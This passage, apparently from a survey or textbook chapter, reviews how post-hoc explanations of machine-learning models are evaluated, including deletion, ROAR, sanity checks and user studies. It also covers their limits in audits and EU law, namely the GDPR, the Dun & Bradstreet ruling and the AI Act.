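The estate agents didn't find out whether their estimates were right until the end of the experiment. Without feedback as they go, people have no good way to learn when a model's explanations point to a mistake. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this lack of feedback is why so many experiments find little benefit. They reanalysed 74 studies from a review by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only 10 had a condition where participants learned the correct answer after each case.

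Their measure is stricter than a comparison with the AI-only control because it compares the combined performance of the person and model with that of whichever does better alone. In the invented lending example, the officers get 65% right unaided and 75% with the model, but the model alone gets 80% right. By this measure, the combination has a negative effect even though the officers do better with the model.

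| Conditions with explanations | Results pooled | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

With explanations but no feedback, people and models together did worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than either alone, although the interval for the difference includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This pattern would make sense if people need feedback to learn what an explanation looks like when the model is wrong.

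None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as easier tasks or weaker models. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen such characteristics one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, but they agree that only an experiment can settle the question.

Feedback is also hard to provide in some settings where people most want explanations. A lender eventually learns which approved applicants failed to repay, but never which refused applicants would have repaid. Its officers could learn from this feedback to recognize when the model wrongly approves a loan, but not when it wrongly refuses one.

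## How explanation methods are tested, and what the tests miss

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually test a new explanation method by computer first. Most of these tests try to measure how faithful an explanation is to the model. They must do this indirectly, because nobody knows exactly what information a complex model uses to make its predictions.

### Deleting the highlighted features

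If a feature matters to a model, removing it should change the output. The deletion test applies this idea to an image classifier as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of each test image by their attributions.
2. Replace the top 10%, for example, with a neutral value such as the average colour.
3. Run the model on the altered images and record how far its accuracy falls.
4. Repeat with larger shares, and compare the result with other methods and with a random ranking.

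The method that produces the steepest fall scores best. A good score shows that replacing the highlighted pixels in this particular way changes the model's output more than replacing other pixels does.

The choice of neutral value can determine which method does better. The invented lender's refused applicant earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and scores 50. Replacing her income with the average of £40,000 moves her score by 10 points, and replacing her debt with the average of £8,000 moves it by 6. SHAP does better than the gradient here because it also compares the applicant with the average, and so ranks income first, while the gradient ranks debt first. If the analyst uses zero as the neutral value instead, each replacement moves the score by 30 points and the two methods tie.

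Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* that deletion also gives better scores to methods that highlight suppressor variables. In the earlier worked example, the model adds $X_2$ to $X_1$ to cancel noise, although $X_2$ is not associated with the outcome. Replacing $X_2$ with its average leaves the noise in place and raises the average squared error from 0 to 1. Replacing a feature that the model ignores, and that is also not associated with the outcome, would not change the error. A method therefore scores better if it highlights $X_2$ than if it highlights the ignored feature, so a good score is no evidence that the highlighted features are related to the outcome.

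A more general problem is that a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything the model saw in training. The model's accuracy may fall because the images are strange, even if the deleted pixels were unimportant. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) deleted a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images had survived, so the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

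### Deleting and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned this observation into a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). The researcher deletes the highlighted pixels from both the training and test images, trains a network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. They trained five networks for each combination of method and share of deleted pixels. They also included two pixel rankings that ignore the model, one random and one from an edge-detecting filter.

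On three photo datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random deletion. Neither did SmoothGrad, which averages 15 noisy gradients. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

If accuracy falls further than with random deletion, the deleted pixels probably contained information that the original network could use. If it doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may contain the same information. Suppose a lender's model relies on postcode, and another feature carries the same information. A model retrained without postcode could use that feature and be just as accurate. An explanation that correctly named postcode would then get no credit under ROAR.

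Hooker and colleagues checked their test on artificial data with 16 features:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label depends only on $z$, and $a$ is zero for 12 of the 16 features, so only four are informative. They tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. The formula suggests that this is because all 16 features share the noise $\eta$. The original model could use the 12 uninformative features as suppressors to subtract that noise, and a retrained model could subtract it using the four that remained. Under ROAR, an explanation method therefore gets no credit for highlighting a suppressor that a new model can do without, but it still gets credit for highlighting one that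 a new model can't replace, such as $X_2$ in the worked example.

A method can also improve its ROAR score without revealing more about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two pixels, in which the first pixel equals the label and the second is noise. Some models use the first pixel and some the second, and an explanation method correctly highlights whichever one the model uses. A map that always highlights the first pixel is the same for every model, so it contains no information about any of them. It still gets a better score than the correct method, because deleting the first pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label.

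They then tried this on real images by blurring the heatmaps. A blur uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the network. Blurring still improved the score, by lowering the retrained networks' accuracy, in 76 of 81 comparisons. A second kind of smoothing improved it in 74. The results were similar for ROAD, a later variant of ROAR. Some differences were small, but their direction was very consistent.

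This is likely because blurring joins scattered pixels into patches, and a missing patch is harder to compensate for. Song and colleagues demonstrated this on bird photographs by deleting either random single pixels or one random rectangle. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks.

| Share of the image deleted | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
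| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither kind of deletion uses the network, but the rectangle scores much better as an explanation on ROAR. This may account for some of the success of VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

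### Randomising the weights or the labels

Another approach is to change the model drastically and see whether the explanation changes too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

In the first test, the researcher replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares each new heatmap with the original. In the second, the researcher shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised them. This network classifies new images no better than chance. If a heatmap of a CT scan stayed the same after the researcher shuffled the diagnoses and trained a new network, it could not have shown anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

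The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and a variant that combines it with Grad-CAM failed. Their heatmaps barely changed even when every weight was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector. The results for Integrated Gradients were mixed. After randomisation, the positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones, but the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible, so someone who looked only at the heatmap could have mistaken it for an explanation of a working network.

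Passing these tests shows only that the explanation depends on the trained weights or on the labels, not that it is right. A procedure that gave each pixel the value of some arbitrary weight in the network would pass the first test but be useless as an explanation.

Whether a method fails depends on the images. Many photographs contain one main object, and heatmaps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports tests on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed these tests, as did the ordinary gradient. Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. Its original failure shows that a plausible heatmap of an ordinary photograph is no evidence that the method works, but it doesn't prove that the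 method ignores the model in every task.

### The missing correct answers

All these tests are substitutes for comparing an explanation with the correct answer, or ground truth, which is unavailable with real data and a complex model. Hooker and colleagues point out that researchers who knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it.

One common substitute is human judgement. A radiologist outlines the tumour in each scan, and a heatmap scores well if it falls inside the outline. This measures plausibility, which is how well the explanation matches what a person expects. If the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the scan, a faithful heatmap exposes this bias by highlighting the tag but gets a low score, while an unfaithful one that highlights the tumour gets a high score. Haufe and colleagues add that a model may use a real pattern that nobody has discovered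 yet, and that experts may believe in a pattern that doesn't exist.

Researchers can instead test a method on cases where they know the answer, either by explaining an interpretable model or by building artificial data with known relevant features. A method that fails on such an easy case is suspect, but one that succeeds may still fail on a deep network trained on hospital records. With artificial data, researchers also know only which features are related to the label, not how the network uses them. If an explanation doesn't match what they expected, it may be wrong, or the network may be using the features in a way they didn't foresee.

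Planting a signal in real data, as in the earlier experiments with tagged X-rays, keeps the data realistic and lets researchers confirm directly that the network uses the signal. But the result applies only to similar signals, since heatmaps that highlighted the tag missed a blurred background.

Researchers have no agreed test for explanation methods because they haven't agreed on what a correct explanation is. Haufe and colleagues warn that developers can make their own method look faithful by choosing a measure that favours it. They propose that researchers first state what the user needs to know, then define a correct answer mathematically, and only then design a method and test it on data where that answer is known.

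### What researchers and practitioners check

Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Tests of faithfulness appeared in 56% and user studies in 11%.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the papers and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). Because the check was so small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 70% to 96%. An error rate of 12% would matter little for the finding that most papers propose methods, but it is as large as the reported share of papers with user studies. The model also recorded only what the papers claimed to do, so the 56% includes weak tests of faithfulness. Many of the papers studied the internal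 workings of networks, and only 18% were about feature attributions and saliency maps. Researchers in human–computer interaction run more user studies, but they publish mostly at other conferences.

In the same team's survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The table shows how respondents evaluated explanations in a recent project. They could give more than one answer.

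| Evaluation | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanation with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks | 38.2% |
| Used quantitative measures | 35.3% |
| Did not check faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |

The most common check was therefore whether an explanation seemed plausible. Of the respondents, 52.9% chose a method partly because it was easy to use or well documented, and 29.4% partly because it was backed by rigorous research. Even so, about three quarters found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful. The survey is too small to give precise figures, since 44.1% is only 15 people, and those who liked explanations may have been more willing to take part.

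People who apply these methods to practical problems evaluate the explanations even less often. *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) reviewed 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied a model, explained it with a post-hoc method and called it explainable. The review counted almost any experiment on the explanations as an evaluation, including a case study, but 152 of the papers (81%) had none. Of the 49 papers that proposed a new explanation method, 16 (33%) evaluated it, compared with only 19 (14%) of the 138 that used existing tools such as SHAP or LIME.

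The review covered only papers that were free to read and mentioned SHAP or LIME, and one person did the full-text screening. The percentage could be different in other papers, but the gap between developers and users makes sense, because someone who applies a popular tool may assume that others have already tested it. But those tests can't show whether the tool works for a different model and a different question.

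### Faults in user studies

Researchers can test explanations on people without having a correct explanation to compare them with, because they can measure whether people make better decisions. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, describe several faults that make such studies less informative than they seem.

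Many studies use a proxy task that is easier to set up than the real one. Participants often predict the model's output, which a loan officer or doctor rarely needs to do. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at predicting the model's output did not show whether explanations would help people make an actual decision.

Participants are often members of the public recruited online. They may not know enough to see that a highlighted symptom makes no medical sense, which would make an explanation look less useful than it is. They may also benefit from being told something any specialist already knows.

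Some studies with real experts have no control condition in which the experts see the AI's prediction without an explanation. In an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists used past surgical records to judge the risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a system that showed a prediction and SHAP values than without the system, but none of them saw the prediction alone.

Trust and satisfaction are poor measures of an explanation because they can rise while decisions get worse. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study of a task that resembled choosing reviewers for scientific papers. Most participants who saw text highlighted by standard explanation methods found it helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions than those who saw only the model's scores. The danger is greater when explanations are used to find bias.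 Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations misled users into trusting biased models, which would have counted as a success in a study that measured only trust.

Even a real improvement in decisions doesn't prove that the explanations were correct. Haufe and colleagues point out that people may adapt their judgement to wrong explanations they have seen before.

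### Two experiments on fraud detection

Two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts show how much an experiment's design can matter. The analysts reviewed past purchases from an online shop that were hard for the shop's model to classify. They first saw only the details of each purchase, then the model's risk score too, and finally an added explanation. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a feature attribution method for decision trees.

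In the first experiment, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent. The analysts had to accept or reject each one, and the researchers measured accuracy and speed. In the second, Amarasinghe and colleagues made several changes:

- 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the shop's real data.
- The analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they do at work.
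- Each condition had 500 purchases instead of 200 or 300.
- Two new conditions showed fake explanations, which listed either random features or plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.
- The main outcome was the money lost through wrong decisions.

To calculate the loss, the researchers put a price on each kind of mistake. Rejecting an honest customer's $100 purchase costs the shop $80 on average, $50 for the chance of losing the sale and $30 for the chance of losing the customer's future business. Accepting a fraudulent purchase of $100 costs $300, including penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Accepting an honest one is worth $400 in the long run. The share of revenue lost is then

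$$\frac{0.8 \times \text{honest purchases rejected} + 3 \times \text{fraudulent purchases accepted}}{4 \times \text{all honest purchases}}$$

with all purchases measured in dollars. The results were as follows.

| What the analysts saw | First: accuracy | First: seconds | Second: accuracy | Second: seconds | Second: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
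| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

The first experiment suggested that the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and that explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made them both faster and more accurate. Adding real explanations slowed them down without significantly improving accuracy or reducing losses, and fake explanations did about as well as real ones.

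The second experiment also shows why accuracy was a poor measure. Because 15% of purchases were fraudulent, someone who accepted every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if honest and fraudulent purchases had the same average value, that person would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the analysts lost.

The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27% to 36% with real explanations. If the researchers had asked only about confidence, they would have judged the explanations favourably.

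Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the design, and the realistic share of fraud is a plausible cause. Chance may also have contributed. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the first experiment's gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. The drop in accuracy when analysts first saw the score was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08). Because the second team changed several things at once, it is unclear which change mattered most.

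The second experiment has weaknesses too. It had only three analysts, who went through the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the fake ones last. They may have been faster with the fake explanations because they had learned to ignore explanations. With 500 purchases per condition, the experiment could also have missed a real gain in accuracy of four or five points.

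Such experiments take up a lot of experts' time. Chen and Talwalkar suggest first screening explanation methods with simulated users. A researcher trains a second model to make the decision from exactly what a person would see, including the explanation. If the explanation doesn't help this model, it probably adds little information about the task. In the fraud setting, the simulation matched the experiment's negative result. A simulation can't predict whether people would use the information an explanation does contain.

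### A test of bias detection

A sound test of whether explanations reveal discrimination would need models known to be biased and unbiased models to compare them with. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether SHAP values help auditors find lending models that discriminate. Researchers could start with realistic loan data, adjusted so that two groups repay equally often. They would call a model biased if its approval rates for the two groups differ by at least 10 percentage points, and unbiased if they differ by less than 1 point. They would train ten models of each of four kinds, all with similar accuracy, then measure approval rates on a large set of new applicants to confirm that each model behaves as intended.

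| | Group membership has a large SHAP value | Group membership has a SHAP value near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | The model penalises one group directly | The model penalises one group through postcode |
| Unbiased | The model corrects for a credit record that understates one group's ability to repay | The model uses neither group membership nor a proxy |

An auditor who only looked for a large SHAP value on group membership would judge half of these models correctly, which is no better than guessing. Auditors could therefore beat chance only if they learned something more from the explanations.

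The participants should be people who audit models for a living. The researchers would randomly assign them to see one of the following for each model:

1. a sample of applications with the model's decisions (the AI-only control),
2. the same sample with SHAP values,
3. the same sample with SHAP values taken from a different model, as a placebo, or
4. the same sample with the approval rate for each group.

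Half of the auditors in each condition would know which attribute to suspect. Each would judge eight models in random order, four biased and four unbiased, without knowing how many of each there were. The main outcome would be

$$J = P(\text{auditor reports bias} \mid \text{biased}) - P(\text{auditor reports bias} \mid \text{unbiased})$$

An auditor who reports bias in every model has a $J$ (detection rate minus false alarm rate) of 0, as does one who never reports it. Suppose SHAP values raise the detection rate from 40% to 70% but also raise the false alarm rate from 10% to 40%. A study with only biased models would show a large benefit, but $J$ would stay at 0.3 because the auditors had only become more likely to report bias.

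The researchers would need about 280 judgements of biased models and 280 of unbiased ones in each condition to have an 80% chance of finding a rise in the detection rate from 50% to 65%, if the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. That means 70 auditors per condition, or somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to be similar. Comparing informed with uninformed auditors would require still more auditors.

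The auditors who see approval rates should identify nearly all the biased models, because the researchers defined bias by those rates. To test whether explanations help auditors find the cause, the researchers could ask each auditor to name one feature to remove or correct, retrain the model with that change, and measure how much of the gap in approval rates remains.

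## What explanations can establish in audits and in law

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually calculated the explanations themselves and had no stake in the result. An applicant who is refused a loan has to rely on the lender, which chooses the explanation method, runs it on a model that nobody else can see, and may face a lawsuit if the result reveals discrimination.

### Explanations from an interested party

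Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call such a context adversarial because the provider and the recipient of the explanation have opposing interests. In a cooperative context they share a goal, as when a company develops a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. Bordt and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are useful there. Their case against using them in adversarial contexts runs as follows:

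1. People want explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and only a true explanation serves these purposes.
2. Reasonable methods give many different explanations of the same decision.
3. Nothing in the model or the data makes one of them uniquely correct.
4. The provider chooses which one to give, and has an interest in choosing one that nobody can use against it.

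They conclude that explanations from the provider can't achieve what the law wants from them.

Their experiments mostly support the second step. In the German credit data, which describe people by 20 features, a common black-box model had more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. The provider can also choose between models. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP values could differ considerably even when they agreed on a patient.

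SHAP values also depend on which people the method compares the applicant with. The applicant whom the invented lender refused earns £30,000 and owes £10,000. When the lender compares her with all applicants, her values are −10 for income and −6 for debt. If it compares her with others in her trade, who earn £30,000 and owe £5,000 on average, the values are 0 and −15. She would conclude from the first pair that her income was the main problem, and from the second that it was her debt.

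The third step is too strong. Each pair of values is the only correct one for its comparison group, so a regulator could remove much of the lender's freedom by fixing the method and the group in advance. But the lender could still choose among equally accurate models. The experiments show that providers have room to choose but don't measure how often they exploit it. Studies cited by Günther and colleagues have shown that a dishonest provider can also make a biased model yield harmless-looking explanations.

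### Checking explanations from outside

Applicants might try to catch a dishonest lender by pooling what it tells them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many cases this would take. Their auditor, who could be a regulator or a group of applicants, sees the features, decision and explanation for each person in a random sample. The auditor can't see the model or choose inputs to test it on.

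In their framework, an explanation for a person $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ around her and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model $f$ inside that region. An anchor has this form, and gradients and LIME have it implicitly. SHAP doesn't, because it doesn't define a region. The error of an explanation is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree:

$$L(x) = \Pr\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr]$$

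The auditor wants to know what share of explanations have an error above some limit $\gamma$, such as 10%. To find out, she needs to see other people in the same regions.

Suppose the lender says it refuses everyone who earns at most £30,000 and owes at least £10,000. If 15% of applicants fit this description, a sample of 1,000 applicants will contain about 150 of them. If the lender refused them all, the auditor can be fairly confident that the rule fails for at most 2% of such people. But if an explanation covers only one applicant in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 other applicants has a 90% chance of including nobody it covers. The auditor then has nothing to compare the explanation with and cannot tell whether the lender made it up.

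Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an auditing procedure that needs, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

cases, where $\epsilon_1$ is the tolerance for the error limit and $\epsilon_2$ the tolerance for the estimated share. If the regions are 1,000 times smaller, the second term is 1,000 times larger. They also proved that no procedure can do much better in the worst case. For any auditor there is a model and a set of explanations for which a sample much smaller than $1/\lambda$ gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time.

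The region an explanation applies to can be extremely small when there are many features. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. A linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, which is about one person in 1.2 billion when there are 20 features.

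Real data may be less awkward than this, and the claim that image heatmaps have similarly tiny regions has been argued for but not measured. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think outsiders can still check anchors for tables with few features. Even then, an explanation that matches the model in its region can mislead in some other way, so passing the check isn't enough reason to trust it. They conclude that auditors need more access to the model. For example, an auditor who could submit her own inputs could place as many as she liked inside a region.

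### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people a right to information about some automated decisions. These are the decisions covered by Article 22, which a computer makes without human involvement and which have legal or similarly significant effects. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about these decisions, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people request the same information. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent to make the decision, the person may also demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

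For years, scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the phrase "an explanation of the decision" occurs only in the non-binding preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It also gave her a score indicating very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that had led to the refusal.

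The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that the agency's information was "contrary to the facts". The mismatch could have been an honest mistake, but the customer had no way to find out. A court-appointed expert thought that, to find out, the customer would need the formula, her own values and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible enough for them to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

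The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court doesn't require it. The invented lender could instead explain its simple formula in plain words. A plausible explanation that doesn't match the model wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't describe what the lender did.

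The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to make it transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A lender that buys a model can therefore demand that the seller provide the information needed to do this, but Article 13 doesn't give loan applicants the same right.

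Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers most of the stand-alone high-risk systems that the Act lists. A person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a deployer's decision if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right also covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

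The EU postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The trade federation Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Article 86, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, is in a separate chapter on monitoring and remedies, so the new dates don't automatically extend to it. However, it covers only high-risk systems, so its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain.

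None of these rules requires a post-hoc method. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, compared the AI Act's duties with the explanations in a tool that helps hospitals decide which patients can leave intensive care. They found that the Act sets obligations without concrete technical requirements. Explanation methods can help a provider meet the duties on transparency and human oversight, but they don't cover all the Act's duties, which also include risk management and record-keeping.

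### Evidence of discrimination

A post-hoc explanation may not be enough to prove discrimination. EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examined whether the results of post-hoc methods could meet these definitions. They conclude that the methods are useful in many cases but can't guarantee the insights they generate, so nobody should rely on them alone to ensure fair outcomes. They also consider the law inadequate for algorithmic decisions.

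The postcode model described earlier approved 80% of group A and 20% of group B. A claimant alleging indirect discrimination would need to show the disadvantage, which these rates do, and identify the neutral rule responsible for it. An explanation could help the claimant identify postcode as that rule. Whether the lender has a good enough reason to use postcodes would still depend on how well they predict repayment and what else the lender could use.

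A counterfactual that changes only the applicant's race comes much closer to answering the legal question of direct discrimination, although it misses proxies such as postcode.

### Contesting a single decision

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) makes a qualified case that counterfactuals help people contest decisions. By its standard, an explanation is useful if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it doesn't prove that the decision was wrong.

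Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant, Kenji. The employer's model would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. The extra year is the smaller change, so a standard search would report it. Kenji could act on this advice and never learn that he had grounds for a complaint. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, even though it involves a larger change. The features that matter for a complaint, such as race and age, are mostly ones that people can't change, so explanations that give useful advice rarely reveal discrimination.

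Disclosing every relevant counterfactual is hard because a decision can depend on a combination of attributes. A model that rejects a woman of colour might still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Three yes-or-no attributes give seven combinations of changes to check, and ten give 1,023. Some counterfactuals also need further evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down after a personality test. It would help him to show that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would also have to show that his condition lowered the result and had little bearing on the job.

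Because the provider may choose counterfactuals that suit it, Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own on the model. Kenji could then ask about race directly.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) are more sceptical in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose the refused applicant learns that the lender would approve someone almost identical to her. If such similar people deserve the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the other person's approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and anchors. Even if the applicant is right about how the model should behave, a conflict with the explanation shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near her case.

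They recommend other kinds of evidence. The simplest is an error in the applicant's data. If the lender's file lists her debt as £10,000 but she owes £5,000, her correct score is 65 and the lender should approve her. She may also have relevant evidence that the model doesn't use, just as a student accused of cheating can show her drafts.

Their least familiar proposal is to report how often equally good models disagree about a person. Suppose the lender's training procedure could have produced many such models, of which 70% would refuse the applicant and 30% would approve her. Whichever decision is right, at least 30% of the models get it wrong. In general, if $\hat d$ is the decision of a randomly drawn model and $d$ the right decision given her features,

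$$\Pr(\hat d \neq d) \;\ge\; \min\{\Pr(\hat d = 1),\, \Pr(\hat d = 0)\}$$

This is a good reason to review the case but a weaker reason to reverse the decision, since most of the models in this example produce the same decision the lender made.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning a decision, which takes stronger evidence than triggering a review, and they deliberately leave out discrimination, where counterfactuals help most. Both papers support letting people query the model. Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to the evidence they recommend, but acknowledge that providing it could be costly and might expose company secrets.

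### What an auditor needs access to

Bordt and colleagues think that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations. She can instead run the model on her own test population and compare approval rates between groups. They object to relying on the provider, not to the explanation methods, which the examiner could still run herself.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
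|---|---|---|
| Provider's explanations | Grounds for a review, in some cases | Whether they match the model, if few people fall in each region |
| A person's own data | Errors in her file | How the model uses the data and treats others |
| Decisions and group membership | Gaps in approval rates | What causes the gaps and whether they are justified |
| Queries to the model | Effects of changing a feature, and approval rates in a test population | Approval rates among real applicants, if they differ from the test population |
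| Model, code and training data | How the provider built the model, and whether a fairer one would be as accurate | Whether the law permits any remaining gap |

Public authorities can obtain much more information than applicants can. Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the personal data and other information they need for their tasks. They could therefore act as the better-informed auditor that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call for, at least where data protection law applies.

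Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to each one. Lenders often don't record ethnicity or religion, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could let some companies measure gaps in approval rates they previously lacked the data to detect.
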